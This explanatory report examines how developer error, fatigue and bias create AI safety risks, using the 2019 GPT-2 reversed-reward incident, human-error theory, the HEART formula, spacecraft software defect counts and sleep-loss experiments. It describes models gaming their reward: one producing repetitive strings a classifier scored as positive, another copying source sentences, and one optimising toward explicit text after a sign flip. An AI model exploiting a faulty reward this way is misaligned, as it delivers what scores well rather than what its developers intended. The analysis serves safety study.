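# Human error in building AI systems: how developers' fatigue, bias and mistakes become safety risks

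## What human error means in building AI systems

Human error in AI development is any action or decision by the people who build an AI system that fails to achieve what they intended, or that follows from a mistaken intention. These people include programmers, data workers, training engineers, evaluators and the managers who decide on release, all called "developers" below. They mistype code, forget steps, choose unsuitable data and misread test results, much as engineers in other fields do. Such errors matter for AI safety because they can change how a system behaves without stopping it from working, which can make it dangerous without anyone intending it. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied human error since the 1940s, mainly in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

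### A reversed sign at OpenAI, 2019

An early case from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, shows how an error can lead to misbehaviour. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were working with GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. GPT-2 had learned to do this from its training data, a large collection of web text. Training adjusts a model's parameters (774 million numbers in this version) in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from the desired output.

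Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way, which no formula defines. So they hired people to judge. These labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best, and each pick is a label, a human answer attached to an example. From some 5,000 labels the team trained a reward model, a second network that gives any continuation a score. Developers now call the program or model that does this scoring a grader. Then came reinforcement learning: GPT-2 wrote a continuation, the grader returned a score (the reward), and training made high-scoring continuations more likely, over two million attempts. The full reward was

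$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the passage, $y$ the continuation, $r$ the grader's score, $\pi$ the model in training, $\rho$ the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ a weight. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from normal language (on average it equals the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between the two models, hence "KL penalty"). It does real work. In a trial without the penalty, with an automatic sentiment classifier as grader, the model wrote strings like "easily easily easily!", which the classifier scored as 99.97% positive.

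At some point a developer refactored the code, that is, rearranged it without meaning to change what it does, and the change reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced incoherent text that anyone could spot, because reversing the whole formula turns the penalty into a bonus for drifting. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty line. On the likeliest reading the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, and training maximised

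$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

which is highest for fluent English that the labellers would like least. Their instructions had told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful. The model therefore soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even after the most innocent passage.

The team was asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished. Some labellers may well have seen the output earlier, since the project's set-up could send them fresh samples during a run. OpenAI's post on the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), puts the usual delay between generating a sample and getting its label back at about 30 minutes. The labellers had no way to stop the run, so the researchers proposed an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly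 line halt it.

### Error, fault, failure, harm

In the 2019 case, the human error was a refactoring that changed something it should have preserved. This introduced a fault, which is a defect in code, data, configuration or training set-up. The fault caused a failure, which is wrong behaviour of the running system. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) makes the same distinction for deep learning, between the misbehaviour a tester observes and the underlying defect. Harm is a further step, which the 2019 case more or less stopped short of. As far as the published accounts go, the only consequences were a wasted training run and whatever the labellers had to read.

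In machine learning, correcting the minus sign fixes the code but not the trained model. The model's parameters already reflect the reversed goal, so the team has to train again.

The standard classification of human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason, whose chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* starts with what the person intended. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip when the person carried out a step wrongly and a lapse when they forgot one. If the actions went as planned but the plan was inadequate to reach the goal, the error is a mistake. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to calculate the dose has made a mistake. For programming, *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) gives a typo as an example of a slip, a misremembered method name as a lapse and a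 badly designed algorithm as a mistake.

The reversed sign could have been any of these types of error. The developer may have typed a minus by accident, forgotten that another part of the program already inverted the value, or believed that a function expected a cost when it expected a reward. Ziegler and colleagues do not say which. (The loss formula printed in their paper also lacks the minus sign needed for minimisation, though this apparently did not affect the experiments.) The type of error matters for prevention because each has its own mechanism and needs its own remedy, as Reason (1995) argues in *Understanding adverse events*. A colleague who rereads the change may well catch a typo, but she will approve the mistake if she holds the same wrong belief about the function.

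The same project also included a clear mistake in Reason's sense. For a second task, summarising articles and Reddit posts, the team told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Everyone followed the plan, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 98% of the time on news articles.

Fatigue and cognitive bias are possible causes of error. A cognitive bias is a systematic deviation from sound judgement, such as anchoring on the first number one hears or looking only for evidence that confirms what one already thinks, which is called confirmation bias. Reason attributes confirmation bias to a memory that stores small theories instead of bare facts. He writes that fatigue is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error, though it makes one more likely, and he lists tiredness, hurry and not expecting a problem among the conditions under which inspectors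 miss defects. The GPT-2 case shouldn't be cited as evidence about fatigue, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that whoever changed the code was tired. Sleep mattered in that case only because it left the run unwatched.

### Why a fault can matter more in machine learning

Ordinary software has plenty of faults that raise no alarm, so the contrast is one of degree. Still, a training run is an unusually good place for a fault to hide. The code with the reversed sign ran to the end without a crash, and a chart of the reversed reward would have climbed just as a chart of the correct one should. Faults in the labels hide as well: Ziegler and colleagues report that they often discovered drops in label quality only after a run was complete, or well after. (How common such silent faults are is a matter for the surveys of machine-learning code and data.)

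Evaluation, the testing of a trained model before anyone relies on it, can share the silent fault it is supposed to catch. When the team asked labellers to compare the copying model's summaries with summaries written by people, the labellers preferred the model's for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers themselves thought the human summaries were better. They attribute this to labellers in a hurry, who rewarded copying in both training and the test because it is quick to check. They call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who supplied its labels.

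Training optimises for whatever the reward specifies, including its mistakes. A wrong sign in an accounting program produces a wrong total, but a wrong sign in a reward sets off two million attempts to find whatever scores best under it, which is why Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The rule against offensive text was a safeguard, but it made the result worse because it taught the grader to score such text lowest, and the flipped sign then made that text the target. This outcome depended on a coincidence, since a second reversal kept the language fluent, and most sign errors would presumably be easy to notice. But training will also optimise an objective that is faulty in other ways. The copying model, for example, was optimising exactly what its developers had unintentionally rewarded.

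The same concern applies to the chain of thought, the reasoning that many later models write out before they answer. Developers read it for signs of what a model is doing, but some have accidentally shown it to a grader and so may have trained the model on it.

Finally, developers seldom build a model from scratch. In the 2019 project, the grader and the model it graded both began as copies of the same GPT-2 model, already trained on general text. Both could have inherited a fault from it, and the grader might then have missed the flaw it needed to penalise. This risk is an inference from how developers build models. Ziegler and colleagues document no inherited fault, and they report no effect of their sign error beyond the run in which it occurred.

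### The person or the organisation

Calling the sign flip "human error" can suggest that finding the person responsible is enough to explain it. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, by a forum user with the pen name Writer, attributes the flip to a typo by one OpenAI researcher. The original paper mentions neither a single researcher nor a typo. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, calls this kind of explanation the person approach. It attributes errors to an individual's forgetfulness, carelessness or negligence, and its remedies are retraining, discipline or another written procedure. An investigator taking this approach would ask who changed the code, whether they had checked it, and who approved it.

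Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks such an investigation stops where it should begin, because human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in a system (Dekker, 2017). He thinks the investigator's job is to find out why people's actions made sense to them at the time. *The New View of Human Error* includes a historical example. In 1947 the psychologist Paul Fitts examined 460 cases of "pilot error" and found that in a large share of them, pilots had confused the flap handle with the landing gear handle. In the GPT-2 case, Dekker would presumably ask what the developer could see while making the change, including whether the names in the code showed if a value was a reward or a cost. He would presumably also ask whether a test passed that should have failed, and why everyone thought it was reasonable to go to bed.

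In *Safety in Complex Systems*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who works on the safety of complex systems, describes human error as a symptom of a system that needs redesign. She counts any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, including the loss of a mission, as an accident. By that definition the wasted run was an accident, even though the model never reached users. She would ask why the training process didn't enforce constraints such as halting a run when its output turns offensive, and why the people best placed to notice had no authority to stop the run. The Andon cord that the researchers themselves proposed is this kind of design remedy.

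Reason favours the system approach but still accounts for individual acts. He compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese: each has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, such as time pressure and fatigue, that designers, builders and managers created earlier. AI developers don't fit neatly into this scheme because they are in both positions. The flipped sign was an active failure during the training run. If the model had gone to users, the error would have been a latent condition that the developers had created before release.

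The dispute is partly empirical. The person approach can help if errors cluster in particular people, but if different people keep making the same error in the same place, the place is at fault. Fitts's handles fit the second pattern, as do the British railway studies that Reason cites, in which a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases where trains passed a red light. Reason also reports that investigators in aviation maintenance judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless, but not the rest. A single incident like the one at OpenAI cannot settle the dispute, but the system approach has a practical advantage there, since a stop button for labellers would have worked no matter who made the change or why.

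### Error among the causes of AI risk

Errors in construction are one of several routes to a dangerous system. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts these routes by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or independently, through the system's own self-modification). The OpenAI bug falls under "by mistake, before deployment". Yampolskiy uses "mistake" more broadly than Reason does. The term covers simple bugs, badly weighted objectives and goals that do not match human values, so it includes slips and lapses.

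Yampolskiy's paper also describes a reversed sign, but under a different heading. In his example, a hacker flips the sign in a medical system's objective, and the system then tries to maximise the number of cancer cases. Under "environment", he describes a cosmic ray that flips the single bit that happened to keep a system friendly. Nearly the same physical change can therefore fall into three of his categories, depending on whether anyone intended it rather than on what the machine then does. This distinction may matter less for prevention than it seems. Leveson's definition of safety covers both inadvertent and intentional losses, and requiring two people to approve any change to the reward code guards against typos and, to some extent, sabotage.

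Yampolskiy considers deliberate malice the most important problem, arguing that a malicious designer can build in every other kind of flaw and is the hardest to defend against. This argument is about the worst case, and errors can occur without a malicious designer. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* lists possible routes to dangerous AI but does not estimate how often each occurs. It has still been influential, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used it as the starting point for its own classification of causes, partly because it was simple and widely cited.

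## Error rates in safety-critical engineering

Yampolskiy's taxonomy does not include error frequencies. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight have needed them for decades, because they have to estimate how likely an accident is, and people cause part of that risk. These engineers predict how often a person will err on a given task and count the faults found in completed work.

Human reliability analysis is the prediction of how often people will make errors in a task. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, the share of attempts at a task that an analyst expects to fail. A value of 0.003 means about three failures in a thousand attempts. Analysts combine these probabilities with the failure rates of equipment such as pumps and valves to calculate the overall risk of an accident.

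### The HEART formula

One of the simplest methods is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British human-factors specialist Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. Risk assessors used it for several British nuclear plants in the early 1990s. Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, a guide for NASA, reproduce its tables and its formula:

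$$P = P_0 \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[(m_i - 1)\,a_i + 1\right]$$

$P$ is the error probability the analyst wants to estimate. $P_0$ is the nominal probability, or how often people fail at this type of task under perfect conditions. The analyst takes it from a list of nine generic tasks, with probabilities ranging from 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed to 0.00002 for responding to a system command with the help of an automated supervisor.

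The rest of the formula adjusts for imperfect conditions. HEART lists 38 error-producing conditions, and $n$ is the number that apply. Each has a multiplier $m_i$, the largest factor by which it can raise the probability. Unfamiliarity has the highest multiplier, at 17, while several conditions have multipliers barely above 1. The assessed proportion $a_i$ is the analyst's judgement, between 0 and 1, of how much of the condition is present. The bracket equals 1 when $a_i$ is 0, so the condition has no effect, and rises to $m_i$ when $a_i$ is 1.

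Suppose a training engineer has to change a configuration file by following written steps, and a colleague glances over the result. The closest generic task is restoring or shifting a system to an original or new state "following procedures, with some checking", with a nominal probability of 0.003. The engineer is short of time, a condition with a multiplier of 11. An analyst might judge that half of the worst case applies, which gives (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. The engineer has also slept at irregular hours all week. Disrupted sleep has a multiplier of 1.1, and even if the analyst applies all of it, the bracket comes to only 1.1. The result is

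$$0.003 \times 6 \times 1.1 \approx 0.02$$

or one error in fifty such changes. Nearly all of the increase comes from the hurry. With the time shortage alone the probability would be 0.018, and with the bad sleep alone it would be 0.0033, hardly different from a rested engineer with all day to spare.

This result may surprise anyone who thinks of tiredness as the typical cause of error. The advice printed beside the multiplier reads, "Only extreme sleep deprivation will cause performance degradation." Three decades later, *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) raised the figure, but only to 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep, compounding. At that rate, someone would have to stay awake for about thirteen days to match the full multiplier for time shortage, though the rule should not be extrapolated that far.

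The same review added two conditions that developers will recognise. Distraction can raise the error probability up to fourfold. The hour of the day makes a difference of about 2.4 between the best time, around four in the afternoon, and the worst, around three in the morning. If our engineer makes the change at three in the morning after a day and a night without sleep, the estimate becomes 0.003 × 6 × 1.2 × 2.4, or about one in nineteen. Even then the hour matters more than the lost sleep, though in practice the two tend to come together. (The experiments on sleep loss, which come next in this report, test this more directly.)

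### How well the estimates hold up

Chandler and colleagues found two validation exercises for HEART, one by Williams himself and one by British Nuclear Fuels, both on the operation of nuclear plants. The results were similar, with 70% of the estimates falling within a factor of ten of the measured value and more than 85% within a factor of a hundred. Estimates tended to be slightly too high, which is the safer direction. Two hours of training raised the share within a factor of ten to about 80%.

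Accuracy to within a factor of ten may be good enough for nuclear safety, where a factor of ten can separate a serious problem from a negligible one, but it isn't good enough for the engineer above. A factor of ten either side of 0.02 gives a range from 0.002 to 0.2, which includes the 0.003 we started from. Validation this coarse can't confirm that disturbed sleep multiplies errors by 1.1, or even that hurry multiplies them by 6. Evidence for the sizes of the multipliers has to come from the laboratory and field studies behind them.

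Those studies provide less support than the table suggests. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and abstracts and found 180 that met their criteria, which included at least ten participants per condition and usable error counts. They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions were still fit for purpose, though Williams was reviewing his own method. They kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it, so the multipliers they kept were not necessarily confirmed. For example, they write that nobody has systematically researched the conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, which has a multiplier of 2.5. That conflict is one of the most useful conditions to understand in a company rushing to release a model.

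Bell and Williams argue that the size of the effects is still an open question, but their existence and ranking are not. This seems reasonable when comparing time shortage with sleep, where the gap is large, but less convincing for conditions with similar multipliers. NARA, a later version of HEART for nuclear plants, also gives time pressure a multiplier of 11, but it gives inexperience a multiplier of 8, compared with 3 in HEART.

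The choice of generic task matters even more. Chandler and colleagues rate HEART's reproducibility as low because different analysts may match the same job to different generic tasks. If we class the configuration change as a "fairly simple task performed rapidly or given scant attention", the nominal probability is 0.09 and the result rises from 0.02 to 0.59, though this also counts the hurry twice. If we class it as a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, the nominal probability is 0.16 and the formula gives 1.06, which is too high to be a probability.

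Multiplying the brackets also assumes that the conditions act independently. A deadline might affect a tired person much more than the product of 6 and 1.1 implies, or it might offset some of the tiredness by keeping her awake. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, includes a separate table for the combined effects of several conditions in its collection of human-error data, so it evidently doesn't consider the question settled.

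### Operators and designers

HEART suits the work of operators, who run existing plants or machines. Their tasks have a right action, which a procedure usually specifies, and the equipment responds soon after they act. The HEART table includes the advice that a system should never take more than four seconds to respond. By contrast, the OpenAI team whose change reversed a reward in 2019 found out what it had done only after a night's sleep.

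Some of an AI developer's work resembles an operator's: copying a file path, setting a value and starting a run are close to HEART's generic tasks. But developers also decide what a reward should measure or whether a test result is good enough for release. No procedure settles these questions, and a wrong choice can look right for months. Reason calls these errors mistakes, and HEART has no generic task that resembles choosing an objective. HEART also lacks a procedure for identifying what could go wrong, so it estimates the probability of a failure without describing the failure.

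Other methods do estimate the probability of errors in thinking. CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, sets the basic probability of a faulty diagnosis at 0.2 and that of an action of the wrong type at 0.003. If those values applied to AI development, a developer would be nearly seventy times as likely to misread a puzzling training curve as to enter the wrong command. I would not rely on that ratio, since Chandler and colleagues knew of no empirical validation of CREAM, but it is plausible that misdiagnosis is the more common error. In *Context and human reliability analysis*, Dougherty (1993) listed errors of diagnosis and decision, and the context in which people make them, among the problems the field had yet to resolve.

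HEART is therefore more useful as a list of conditions to look for than as a source of error rates, and its figure of 0.02 should not be taken as the error rate of AI developers. Several of the conditions describe a training run fairly well, including poor feedback, a weak signal in a lot of noise, and no obvious way to reverse an action.

### Whether software has a failure probability

Leveson, the safety engineer, objects to assigning failure probabilities to software. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for valves by observing how often many similar ones wear out, but software does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, it normally does the same thing every time. When software contributes to an accident, it has often done exactly what its designers specified, but the designers had misunderstood what the system needed. On this view, engineers who assign software a failure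 rate are treating design errors as random wear, and may reassure managers about a hazard that nobody has looked for.

In practice, a trustworthy error rate would also be hard to obtain without investigations into how the software was developed. In her paper on software in spacecraft accidents, Leveson complains that investigators of several accidents implicated the software in their reports but never examined its development.

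NASA included software errors in its risk assessment for the Space Shuttle. According to Orr's *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015), the assessment put the risk of a catastrophic software error during ascent at 1 in 4,400 for one of the last flights. The corresponding figure for the first flight, in 1981, was 1 in 600, counting only cases in which the ejection seats also failed. Orr had tested parts of this software before the first flight, and his later analysis helped bring software into the assessment.

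One of Orr's cases shows why it can make sense to give a software failure a probability. In September 1981, the crew of the second flight were in a simulator, practising an emergency landing in Spain, when all four main computers froze. A routine had restarted before finishing its first pass, without resetting a number that determined which section of code ran next. It jumped into unrelated code, and the computers ended up in an endless loop. This could happen only if the computers detected the third engine's failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second's. Engine failures aren't deterministic, even though the code was, so it makes sense to ask how likely the trigger was, and Orr puts it below 1 in 240.

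However, that answer depends on knowing the fault, and nobody knew about this one when the first flight carried it into space. A risk assessment also has to cover undiscovered faults, and the best an analyst can do for those is extrapolate from how earlier faults were found. I think Leveson's objection still mostly holds for such faults.

### Faults counted in spacecraft software

The Shuttle records are unusually good for such an extrapolation. Before the first flight, the project logged 2,764 problem reports that it classified as errors in the main flight software. These came from 16 major releases to test laboratories, crew training and vehicle checkout, so the total excludes errors that programmers corrected before release. Orr applies a ratio of 1 in 50 from later flights to estimate that about 55 of the errors could have killed the crew, and he thinks the true share in the early releases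 was probably higher.

These counts don't translate directly into a defect density, the number of faults per thousand lines of code. The original computers held at most 104,000 words of memory, which limited how much code could run at once but doesn't tell us the number of lines.

When the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, in an accident that software did not cause, its flight software still contained more than 300 errors that people would discover over the next 25 years. One of them could have cut off fuel to the Shuttle's control jets if an emergency changed type at the wrong moment, and switching to the backup software would not have helped. IBM's testers found it that March, after it had flown on 24 missions. After flights resumed in 1988, the team found no further errors in flown software that could have killed the crew.

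Part of the explanation is that the project could do little testing early on. Orr describes a check of the navigation hardware's calibration that needed 18 hours on a test computer. He had three hours each weekend, so one run took six to seven weeks, and he could not have shortened it by being more careful. The limited test time is a latent condition in Reason's sense, and an engineer applying HEART to Orr's own actions would miss it.

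*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) is the best-known analysis of software errors in the uncrewed Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. It examined the causes of errors found during integration and system testing, after engineers had put the parts together but before launch. Lutz classified 87 errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. One can read these numbers as a success for the testers, who caught the errors on the ground.

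The errors most commonly arose from requirements, the statements of what the software must do. If a requirement omits a situation the spacecraft will meet, a programmer can implement it perfectly and still produce a dangerous program, and code review against the same requirement won't reveal the omission. The copying summariser at OpenAI had a similar origin.

In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue that developers of complicated embedded systems keep discovering requirements after deployment, and that it is unrealistic to expect them to settle the requirements early and then concentrate on the code. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, they had also studied seven spacecraft whose onboard software needed new requirements after launch. An error count that stops at launch therefore misses some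 requirements that the developers did not yet know about.

### Anomalies in military aircraft code

Actual densities are available for military avionics. Andy German, who led a group of safety engineers at the British defence company QinetiQ, published them in CrossTalk (2003), a journal of defence software engineering. The method behind them was static analysis, which examines code without running it. The systems ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and included flight control, engine control and anti-skid brakes. His figures, in anomalies per thousand lines, vary enormously with the programming language:

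| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (generated automatically) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PL/M | – | 20 | – |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (generated automatically) |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK (a restricted form of Ada) | – | 4 | – |

Anomalies here include variables that the program reads before giving them a value and dead code that can never run, and they need not ever cause a failure. About 1% of them had safety implications. German estimates that an average military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code. At the average anomaly density for Ada, that would mean 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them relevant to safety if the 1% holds for every language.

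Much of this code had already been tested. The aviation standard DO-178B demands more extensive tests for its most critical software, Level A, than for Level B, yet German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two. He concludes that static analysis finds anomalies that even thorough testing misses. He is probably right, but many of the anomalies are probably also nearly harmless, which would explain why tests fail to trigger them.

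German recommends SPARK and advises against C. His data fit that advice but can't establish it, because he did not have the same team write the same system in both languages, and teams that choose SPARK probably care more about correctness to begin with. Automatically generated C had fewer anomalies than the average Ada, so part of the apparent effect of language may come from people writing the code by hand.

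The British company Praxis combined SPARK with formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, on projects such as Tokeneer, an entry-control system for the US National Security Agency. The average of 4 in German's table comes from avionics, so it doesn't measure Praxis's defect rate. Formal verification also doesn't remove the problem that Lutz found, because the specification itself can be wrong. German makes the same point about static analysis, which doesn't show that the developers started from the right requirements.

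### What a density leaves out

These numbers don't show whether spacecraft programmers are better or worse than the people who write brake controllers, because they measure different things. Orr counts confirmed errors, Lutz counts only those with serious potential effects, and German counts anything that his analysts considered anomalous. A thousand lines of assembler also do far less than a thousand lines of Ada, so programs with the same error density can do very different amounts of work per error.

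An error rate also depends on when the errors are counted. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes a gap of six to nine months between the delivery of each Shuttle software release to NASA and its first flight, during which NASA did its own verification. The same release would have a lower error density at launch than at delivery, and the difference would not reflect more careful programming.

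Measured defect density also depends on how hard people look for faults. A low density can mean few faults or little searching, and a count made in 1986 would have missed the 300 errors then aboard the Shuttle. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to know what happened to the software over a long period. *Defect patterns and structural properties in a mature well-specified software system* lists the requirements as high-quality failure records, access to the source code and excellent version control, which keeps a history of every change. Few projects can supply all three.

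### Why training runs have no comparable rate

There is no agreed unit for calculating an error rate for training runs. Lines of code are a poor choice, because a configuration file of a few dozen lines can determine what a model learns over millions of steps, and the data and the reward matter as much as the program. Counting errors per run is also problematic, because an hour-long trial and a months-long run would each count as one, although the longer run has many more chances for mistakes.

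The number of errors is no easier to establish. German's analysts could check code against the rules of a language and, if there was one, a specification, but Ziegler and colleagues had only their labellers' judgement to check against. A run with a silent fault may also be recorded as a success. Researchers outside the companies mostly hear of errors that someone noticed and chose to disclose, so they can't tell how many errors went unnoticed or how many runs had none.

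The Shuttle team had one body of software that stayed in service for thirty years. Developers of AI systems change the code, data and objective from one run to the next, so they may learn little about the current run from faults they find late. A company could still measure a narrower error rate by logging every configuration change, having someone independently recheck a random sample, and reporting the share that did not do what the developer intended. That rate could be compared with HEART's one in fifty, at least for the routine part of the work.

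## Experiments on sleep loss, time pressure and attention

HEART's multipliers for lost sleep (1.2 for every 24 hours) and for a shortage of time (up to 11) are not specific to programming. A more direct approach is to put programmers under one of these conditions, give them a task and count their errors. If researchers assign the programmers to groups at random, a difference between the groups comes from either the condition or chance. Researchers can rarely choose at random who loses a night's sleep, so they may have to settle for a quasi-experiment, which forms the groups in some other way.

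### A night without sleep

Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018), in *Need for Sleep*, ran a quasi-experiment on sleep loss at the University of Basilicata in Italy. At nine o'clock one morning in December 2015, 45 final-year computer science students came to a laboratory. Twenty-three had agreed to stay awake the night before, and the other 22 had slept for about six and a half hours. They had 90 minutes to write a Java program that translates English into Pig Latin, a word game in which "hello" becomes "ellohay". A card listed eight requirements, from setting up the program to preserving capitals and punctuation. The students were supposed to work test-first, writing a small test that fails and then the code that makes it pass.

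The researchers ran each program against 13 checks that the students had not seen. Rested students passed 28.6% on average (just under four checks) and sleepless students 14.4% (just under two). A gap this large would be very unlikely if the groups did not really differ (p = .005). Because testing three hypotheses raises the chance of a false alarm, the researchers divided the usual threshold of .05 by three, and the p-value is still below the resulting threshold of about .016.

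The other two results point in the expected direction, but either could be a false positive. Software that logged the students' work recorded an average of 4.3 development activities per sleepless student and 7.6 per rested one (p = .035). Sleepless students followed the test-first practice in 25% of their activities, compared with 45% for rested students (p = .046).

### Whether tired programmers write code half as good

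In the experiment by Fucci and colleagues, the share of failed checks rose from 71.4% for rested students to 85.6% for tired ones, a factor of 1.2. A popular reading of this result is that tired programmers write code half as good. Fucci and colleagues write that such code is about 50% more likely to miss the specification, which their numbers do not support. The factor of 1.2 equals HEART's multiplier for 24 hours of lost sleep, but the match hardly confirms that multiplier, because the rested students already failed so many checks that the factor could not have exceeded 1.4.

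The score also mixes correctness with progress. A student who wrote a few flawless functions and ran out of time could score the same as one who attempted everything and made mistakes throughout. Nobody in either group passed more than seven of the 13 checks, and the log recorded no completed activity for six sleepless students and one rested student. Part of the gap between the groups is therefore probably due to students who were stuck or slow. The distinction matters for safety because faulty code may spoil a training run without anyone noticing, whereas slow work delays it.

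We also cannot attribute the whole gap to sleep, because the students chose their own group. The two groups had nearly equal grades. In an earlier homework assignment, those who later stayed awake had passed 70.4% of the checks and the others 76.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But in that assignment, the students who later stayed awake had already followed test-first practice less often, in 10% of their activities compared with 23% (p = .013), which undermines the experiment's finding on that practice.

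The averages above leave out eight of the 23 sleepless students. Everyone in that group took a ten-minute vigilance test twice, once when rested and once on the morning of the experiment. The test required them to press a key whenever a symbol appeared. The team excluded anyone who did better that morning than when rested on any of five measures, assuming that they had slept. This is a strict rule for a test on which scores vary anyway, but it made little difference. With all 23 included, the sleepless group passed 15.1% and the p-value was .006.

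A more serious problem is that the estimated loss of half is very imprecise. Fucci and colleagues report an effect size of −0.498 on Cliff's *d*, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other and always lies between −1 and 1. Their 95% interval runs from −1.58 to −0.20, so it can't belong to that measure. It does fit the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is about −0.9. On that reading, the true loss could be anywhere from about 3 to 25 percentage points, or roughly a tenth to more than four fifths of the rested students' score.

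All the participants were also novices, with half a year of professional experience on average, and most called themselves inexperienced in test-first work. Sleep loss might harm experienced developers' work less, because more of it is routine, or more, because they take on harder problems. Fucci and colleagues published their materials and asked for replications with other levels of experience and with several days of reduced sleep. A single quasi-experiment with these limits makes it likely that a sleepless night harms novice programmers' work, but its estimate of the harm shouldn't be applied to AI companies.

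### Attention, reasoning and short nights

How far the result extends to other programming work depends on which abilities suffer most. In their meta-analysis of short-term sleep deprivation, Lim and Dinges separate simple attention (noticing a signal and reacting to it) from reasoning. Individual laboratory studies suggest that this distinction matters. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* compared people's performance on the evening before a sleepless night with their performance the next day, and found that the effect on simple attention was the largest among the abilities tested. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, reaction times on a vigilance test rose from 286 to 316 milliseconds after a sleepless night. The same people did no worse on the n-back test of working memory, in which they had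 to recognise an item from a few steps earlier in a sequence. However, they also answered several other tests faster after the sleepless night, presumably because they had practised, and practice could also have hidden some harm to working memory.

If sleep loss harms attention most, it should mainly affect tasks such as comparing a long configuration file with the intended values, watching a training run for odd output, or noticing a misplaced minus sign. Choosing a training objective, or working out why a model behaves strangely, depends more on reasoning and might suffer less. The Pig Latin task needed both attention and reasoning. In an analysis they had not planned, Fucci and colleagues found that the share of edits that repaired misnamed or superfluous code was about 54% higher among the sleepless students, which looks like inattention. A compiler rejects many such slips, so they take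 time to fix but don't stay in the program, whereas it would accept a reversed sign. I would not assume that sleep loss spares reasoning, because one sleepless student also wrote that the problem was simple but that logical thinking had become very difficult.

Long hours at AI companies are more likely to cause a series of short nights than total sleep loss, so experiments on total sleep loss are also a poor guide to their effects. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, a meta-analysis, left out studies of shortened sleep because its effects may differ from those of total sleep loss. *Does One Night of Short Sleep Matter?* (Wüst, Capdevila and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier results on a single short night as mixed. Fucci and colleagues cite a study of more than 31,000 users of Microsoft products, whose typing and clicking slowed by up to 4% after a night of less than six hours' sleep. After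 two such nights in a row, recovery could take up to six days. A 4% slowdown is small, and slower typing isn't the same as more faults, but the long recovery suggests that the effects of short nights may accumulate, which an experiment on one night would miss.

### Testing against the clock

Time pressure is easier to study because researchers can simply shorten a deadline. *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing* (Salman, 2019) reports an experiment on whether time pressure strengthens confirmation bias in software testers. Testers show this bias when they check that a program does what it should and neglect ways to break it. At the University of Oulu in Finland, 43 master's students designed tests for MusicFone, an application that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts. The experimenters sent students to two rooms alternately as they arrived,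 which roughly approximates random assignment. Students in one room had 30 minutes and three reminders of the time left, while those in the other had 60 minutes. Students in a pilot had needed about 45 minutes.

The researchers then sorted the tests by whether the written requirements covered the behaviour in question. If the requirements say only that a phone-number field accepts digits, a test with digits is consistent with them. A test with a plus sign, as in an international number, goes beyond them and counts as inconsistent. Each student's bias score was

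$$z = \frac{c}{C} - \frac{ic}{IC}$$

where $c$ and $ic$ are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests that the student designed, and $C = 18$ and $IC = 50$ are the numbers that the researchers considered possible. A score of 0 means equal coverage of both kinds, and 1 means that the student covered every consistent test and no inconsistent one.

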